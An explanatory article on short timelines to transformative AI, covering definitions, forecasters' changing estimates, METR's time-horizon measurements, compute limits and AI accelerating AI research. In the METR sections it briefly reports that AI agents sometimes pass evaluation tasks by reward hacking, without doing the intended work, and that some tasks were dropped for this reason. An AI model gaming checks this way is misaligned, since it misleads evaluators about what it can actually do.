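# Short timelines to transformative AI and how it could disrupt states and economies

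## What do "transformative AI" and "short timelines" mean?

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers, company leaders and officials have "short timelines", meaning that they see a serious chance of it arriving within a few years. They argue that economies and governments would have less time to adjust than the decades they had with earlier technologies. Two people with short timelines may still have quite different AI systems in mind, and may disagree about which event would count as the arrival of transformative AI.

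### Ability and effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, roughly as AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters decide for themselves what "skilled" and "nearly all" mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more exact definitions. It requires AGI to be commercially available, to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, has a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that AI able to do most remote jobs could fail the Metaculus definition because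 robotics lags behind, and that AI could also meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs.

The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

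The definition by effect goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed it. Transformative AI, in his rough version, brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version lists three ways to qualify:

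- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver.

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague, quantified the idea in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, or grows about 32% a year. People kept taking the term to mean something much milder, which Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed on popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far smaller change.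 He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the transition after the first industrial revolution had a larger effect on them than the Black Death and both world wars.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of transformative AI. All three involve some change that is practically irreversible, but they differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. Transformative AI would change most areas of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI would match the industrial revolution, so Karnofsky's concept corresponds to this highest level. The lower levels still matter for the stability of states. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed relations between the great powers but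 had little effect on economic growth.

An AI system's effect on the world therefore doesn't depend only on how general its abilities are. Karnofsky imagined systems that speed up technology enormously by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. These systems could lack many human abilities and need not be called AGI. A machine could also meet every test of general ability and change little for years, because it costs too much to run, the law keeps it out of certain jobs, or firms have not reorganised their work around it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies with very broad uses often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions.

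### Four dates of arrival

People who say "AI will arrive in 2030" may mean any of four successive dates: when a system first exists in a laboratory, where only the company's staff can use it; when the company starts selling it; when it is widely used; or when its effects are large enough to show in national statistics such as output per hour worked.

The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when it is on sale. Cotra's definition is met only when the effect appears in growth statistics. Her forecasting method, however, estimated when somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative system, which might happen before such a system exists even in a laboratory. She used this date as a proxy for arrival and explained why it could be too early or too late. Developers might have the money but lack suitable data, or a collection of cheaper specialised systems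 might have the same effect sooner.

People also disagree about how long the gaps last, and their length greatly affects economic growth. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He guesses ten years for AI, which has spread faster so far. If he is right, a finance ministry that waited for productivity figures would be reacting to AI that a laboratory had finished a decade earlier.

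### Timelines as probability distributions

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it can differ from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to be lopsided like this because arrival can be delayed by far more than it can be brought forward.

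Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year they would agree if they did. A panellist who answers 80% and gives 2050 as the median year has put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, because the second answer covers only the 80% of futures in which AGI is recognised this century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different condition. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the group's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. For anyone who expects such a slowdown, those dates are too early.

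Having short timelines means putting substantial probability on AGI or transformative AI arriving within about five years. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", and someone with short timelines can have a median estimate well beyond five years. Views of how soon is soon enough to act on have also shifted. Cotra told Filan that the question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. She said that if the earliest plausible date had been decades later, slow investments such as work with high-school students would have looked more attractive, and AI-specific investments less so.

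### Three milestones on the way

Because people define AGI so differently, the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped forecasting "AGI" and uses narrower milestones instead. Three of these recur throughout the debate.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this point and still keep its engineers if they and the AI did better together than either did alone.

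The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Beyond coding, it requires "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work, including law, medicine and computing, but the milestone does not cover physical work. The AI Futures Project uses a more precise definition in its model: given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, since there might not be enough chips.

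A forecaster might expect the Automated Coder in 2028, the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2030 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2034. One newspaper could report that she expects AI to replace programmers in two years, and another that she expects human-level AI in eight. Both reports would accurately describe the same forecast, because they refer to different milestones. If she also expects slow adoption, she could predict that economic growth will stay at ordinary rates until 2040.

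### The argument in five premises

The case that AI could soon disrupt states and economies joins a forecast about technology to a claim about society. Its premises are these:

1. AI capabilities keep rising fast.
2. AI research itself becomes automated, which makes them rise faster.
3. The resulting ability extends to most other work.
4. That ability changes how economies produce things and who holds power.
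5. Institutions adapt more slowly than the change.

Most of the interesting critics accept some of these and reject others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives an example from the start of the list. Someone may expect AI's scores on standard tests to climb quickly but still have long timelines, because they doubt that the tests reveal much about real work. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the start-up Mechanize.

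The premises also support different parts of the argument, so it does not always fail if one of them is false. Without automated AI research, AI may still come to do most work, but later. If AI never extends far beyond software and science, mass unemployment looks much less likely, but surveillance or weapons could still destabilise a state, as in Karnofsky's third route. Slow adoption would weaken the argument more, because it would give institutions the time that the last premise assumes they lack. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worry, conversely, that a rapid rise might prevent entrepreneurs from finding new uses for labour the way they did in earlier waves of automation.

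Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. A person can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely. A one-in-three chance of such an upheaval would still be a large risk for any government to ignore.

### Estimates from 2020 to "AI 2027"

Cotra told Filan that around 2020, people interested in the question fell into two groups. Some followed the inventor Ray Kurzweil in reasoning that a computer as powerful as the human brain was already cheap, or nearly so, and that AGI would arrive any day. Others thought current methods could never produce AGI and predicted dates about 70 years away. Cotra thought so little was known that sensible forecasts should spread probability across the years in between.

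In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra argued that Kurzweil's approach left out the larger expense, which is finding the program that makes a brain-sized computer intelligent, and she tried to estimate it. In modern AI, that program is found through training, a vast process of trial and error. Her central estimate was that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly one per synapse. She assumed that a transformative model would have to be ten times bigger, since human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones, and extrapolated from existing systems how much computation it would take to train. She then estimated when cheaper computing and growing budgets would make that training affordable.

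Estimates of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so the forecast dates also varied widely. Karnofsky's summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The most common objection was that trial and error could not produce human reasoning without some fundamentally new idea. Karnofsky answered that this might be true, but that it would support later dates only if researchers could not find the missing idea within several decades, even with money and talent pouring in. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but judges that its date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040.

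Nearly all other forecasters also shortened their timelines. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later, their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Over four years, the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years away to five, though its definition is awkward. 80,000 Hours also reports forecasts from two groups with strong records on political and economic questions. In 2022, the group with little expertise in AI gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, which had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

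Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also works at the AI Futures Project, have repeatedly estimated when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects their median estimates. By AGI, they mean something like Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
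|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The earliest figure is reconstructed from a forecast of 40% by 2040. The gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three in 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. He did so partly because, by July 2022, he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. But he attributes a later change, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Because forecasters who know each other can influence one another in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

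In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond the best humans, during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast from when they began writing, rather than a date the group had settled on, Lifland explained on a podcast (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's most likely year with the date the group's newer model gave when every parameter was set to its median, and reported the difference as a delay, even though the two numbers measure different things.

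## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

By the best-known measure, the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes this measure, which it calls the time horizon. Several re-analyses have found similar growth rates. Using this trend to predict a date for AGI is much harder, because METR's tasks differ from most people's work and nobody knows how long a time horizon AGI would need.

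### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed grading each task by how long it takes a skilled person, because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. An AI system that goes from 60% to 80% on a set of programming puzzles has improved, but the score doesn't show what work it can now do.

METR measures the length of a task by hiring people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and timing them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

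AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. These agents are language models with software that lets them run commands and edit files. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", where the agent passes without doing the intended work.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, with success plotted against the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to:

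p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. These figures give a β of about 0.56 and imply that the model would succeed on roughly a third of attempts at 48-hour tasks.

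In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon describes how much human labour the AI can replace. People often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for 12 hours, but the AI usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

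### The doubling time

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon under both task sets, with confidence intervals where METR reports them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
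| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows less than fourfold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days.

The new tasks made recent progress look faster partly because they lowered the scores of old models. The score for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The four-month figure therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chose, although both sets show growth speeding up.

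*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete each task, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Bias from how METR assigned tasks to people remains untested. If it gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI progress would look slower than it is.

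William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents an equal gain in capability. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easier range after GPT-4, which may have made progress since 2023 look faster than it was. But this can't explain all of the speed, because horizons also grew quickly beyond that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, a doubling every three to four months.

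The most recent results are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

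### Extending the trend

If growth continues at a constant rate, the horizon after a time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at H₀ and has a doubling time of d, it reaches a target H after a time of d × log₂(H/H₀).

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours.

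| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at 131 days each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

The highest starting value now looks wrong. It would have put AI past month-long tasks in October 2026, but METR's November results were closer to week-long tasks. The faster trend, starting from 16 hours, reaches 40 hours (one work week) in early September, which fits those results fairly well.

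An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount. If the true horizon in March was half the estimate, each date slips by one doubling time, or about four months. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. A work-year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, which would be reached in September 2028 at the faster rate and April 2030 at the slower one.

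The required reliability also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a twelfth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.6 doublings. If later models have a similar ratio, AI will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 15 months after it reaches 50%. An employer who needs month-long projects to succeed 80% of the time would have to wait until about September 2028, even on the faster trend.

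### METR is running out of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 contains 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the task set "nearly saturated". Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's website warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

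With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on the statistical method. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the horizon to about seven hours, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

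The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that four-fifths of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

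Reward hacks are another problem, since a few illegitimate passes among 31 long tasks could noticeably raise a model's score. METR rescores suspicious runs by hand and removed some tasks from the original set because agents could too easily pass them by reward hacking.

Because of these problems, any single horizon may be wrong by a factor of two or more. They affect the trend much less, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler estimates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the dates above by about five months.

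### Most work is messier than METR's tasks

METR's tasks are mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one a new recruit could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

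AI probably does better on tasks with easily checked results because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can immediately check whether the model succeeded, such as whether code runs or a proof holds, and less well for tasks like choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

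Ramez Naam makes the most quantitative version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. For September 2026, his extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

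Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from scores on other tests. METR's reported 50% horizon in November was about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is still a twelfth of that, it is a little over three hours, and the gap with OpenAI shrinks from 133-fold to about 17-fold. A comparison at roughly 50% success gives a similar result. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is 10 to 20 times shorter than METR's 40 hours. The remaining gap is still large, and AI would need about a year and a half to close it at METR's rate of growth.

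A more important question is whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as it is on METR's tasks. Naam argues that it isn't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for Opus 4.6, that rise amounts to nearly three doublings of the horizon in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend. Neither calculation is conclusive, because the kinds of task that staff give to AI may have changed over those months. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six of the best models on the staff's everyday work, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

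### No particular horizon means AGI

Even if the trend in time horizons were measured perfectly, we couldn't use it to predict when AGI will arrive without knowing what horizon AGI requires. The AI Futures Project has used time horizons to forecast its Automated Coder milestone, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

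Some people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. As Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, they reason that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for projects lasting weeks should manage projects lasting months without learning much more. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can build a major feature over several weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project with a million lines of code. The objection seems right about people, but it may not apply to AI, which already knows far more than a junior programmer and may be missing different things. So far the data don't show a clear departure from exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity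 at a fixed date.

### A broader index of AI tests

METR's trend covers a narrow range of work, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

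The ECI also shows progress accelerating in early 2024, to roughly twice its previous pace. This makes it less likely that the faster trend in time horizons comes only from METR's choice of tasks. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because both rely on tests that are easy to mark, and companies work hard to do well on such tests.

A ten-point gain on the ECI does not represent a fixed amount of extra useful work, so the index is better for ranking models and spotting changes of pace than for predicting what a model will be able to do. The measured pace can also depend on which models are compared. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. When outside analysts converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and compared it with other companies' models, it was close to the existing trend. Todd's favoured explanations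 for the jump on Anthropic's index are that the company had been behind and caught up, or that it had used an unusually large amount of computation.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence of what AI can now do comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture a month earlier. That conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. OpenAI also supplied a formal version of the proof for the proof-checking program Lean.

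*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by the forum writer djbinder, examines how common such results have become. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before the post appeared in early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight to find, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

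A time horizon can't describe these achievements, because nobody knows how long a person would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People had tried for more than 160 years without success. The results refute the claim that AI can only recombine solutions it has already seen. They are also evidence against the simple view that AI handles short tasks first and long ones later, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same month as METR's finding that the models it tested could not design a useful test for its staff.

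However, results are easiest to check in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so AI can make a huge number of attempts and keep whatever works. This approach also helps in parts of computer science and engineering, but much less in management, diplomacy or most laboratory science, where it can take months to find out whether an idea was good.

### Computation, money and electricity

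How long these trends last depends largely on the computation and algorithms available to companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together, these estimates imply that "effective compute", which combines both effects, grew by a factor of 11 to 14 each year.

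Training costs rose more slowly, by about 2.4 times a year, because chips became cheaper to use and training runs became longer. At that rate, a $1 billion run in 2027 would be followed by one costing about $14 billion in 2030. Companies can pay for such runs only if investors keep funding them or customers pay enough for AI.

Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He likes revenue as a measure of progress because it is hard to game, since firms seldom pay more and more for something useless. The increase comes mainly from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Some of that growth may have come from taking market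 share from competitors, which a company can't keep doing once it has most of the market.

Part of the recent speed may also be temporary. When companies began to use reinforcement learning heavily, it took up a small share of their training computation, so they could increase it tenfold without raising total spending much. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this rapid scaling drove the acceleration since 2024, doubling times should lengthen again towards seven months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown yet. AI's own contribution to research may also be shortening doubling times. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests such an effect.

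The physical limits are harder to overcome than the financial ones. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined electricity, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip production would have allowed a training run about four times larger, and the data supply would have allowed one about ten times larger. A single site might get one to five gigawatts, roughly the output of one to five large nuclear reactors, so the largest runs would probably need several sites.

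Chips were already scarce in 2026. The price of renting them had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote in the spring. An Nvidia H100 chip then cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5. Todd thinks that if AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the rental price might approach a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. AI companies would then earn more from each chip, but would give up more revenue for every experiment they ran.

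If computing power grows more slowly after about 2030, further progress will depend more on better algorithms. This is one reason many forecasters put a lot of probability on AGI arriving in the next few years and less on each year after that. Those who think AGI needs only a few more years of rapid scaling expect it before the slowdown, while those who think it needs much more scaling may expect it decades later.

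## Is AI speeding up AI research, and could that feed on itself?

Leading AI companies now use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones. Estimates of how much this speeds up progress range from little more than 10% to a near-doubling. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, progress could keep accelerating even without more computing power, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on how much research each improvement makes possible and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

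### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the company's unreleased models.

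METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR team was not unanimous.

The part of the case that METR could publish rests mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

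Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. But Anthropic's more recent internal models continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

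METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said AI lets colleagues test many more ideas, including ones they would once have dropped because the experiments took too long to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

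Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, so its judgement deserves much more weight than a company's own claim, though readers still have to take it largely on trust.

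Public data suggest a different explanation. According to Epoch AI, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025, so the company may have benefited later from the same new training method. This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR saw Anthropic's data on each kind of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

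### Why researchers would have to be about ten times faster

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

She starts from the fact that AI capability depends on both training computation and algorithms. Training computation kept growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase in pace. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that algorithms normally provide about two-thirds of progress and training computation the other third. If algorithms improve s times as fast as before, the overall pace becomes:

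(2/3) × s + 1/3

For the overall pace to double, s must be 2.5, or 3 if algorithms normally provide only half of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research speed = labour^0.5 × experimental computation^0.5

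If experimental computation stays on its old trend, doubling research speed requires four times the effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, but they can't suddenly hire much faster. AI therefore has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is about tenfold.

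A tenfold uplift in this sense is an extreme claim, because it would require every researcher to think, read, meet and type ten times faster. Greenblatt calls this "serial labour acceleration" and distinguishes it from having ten times as many employees, which would help much less. It also differs from doing this week's tasks ten times faster, because those tasks include low-value ones that people would never have done without AI.

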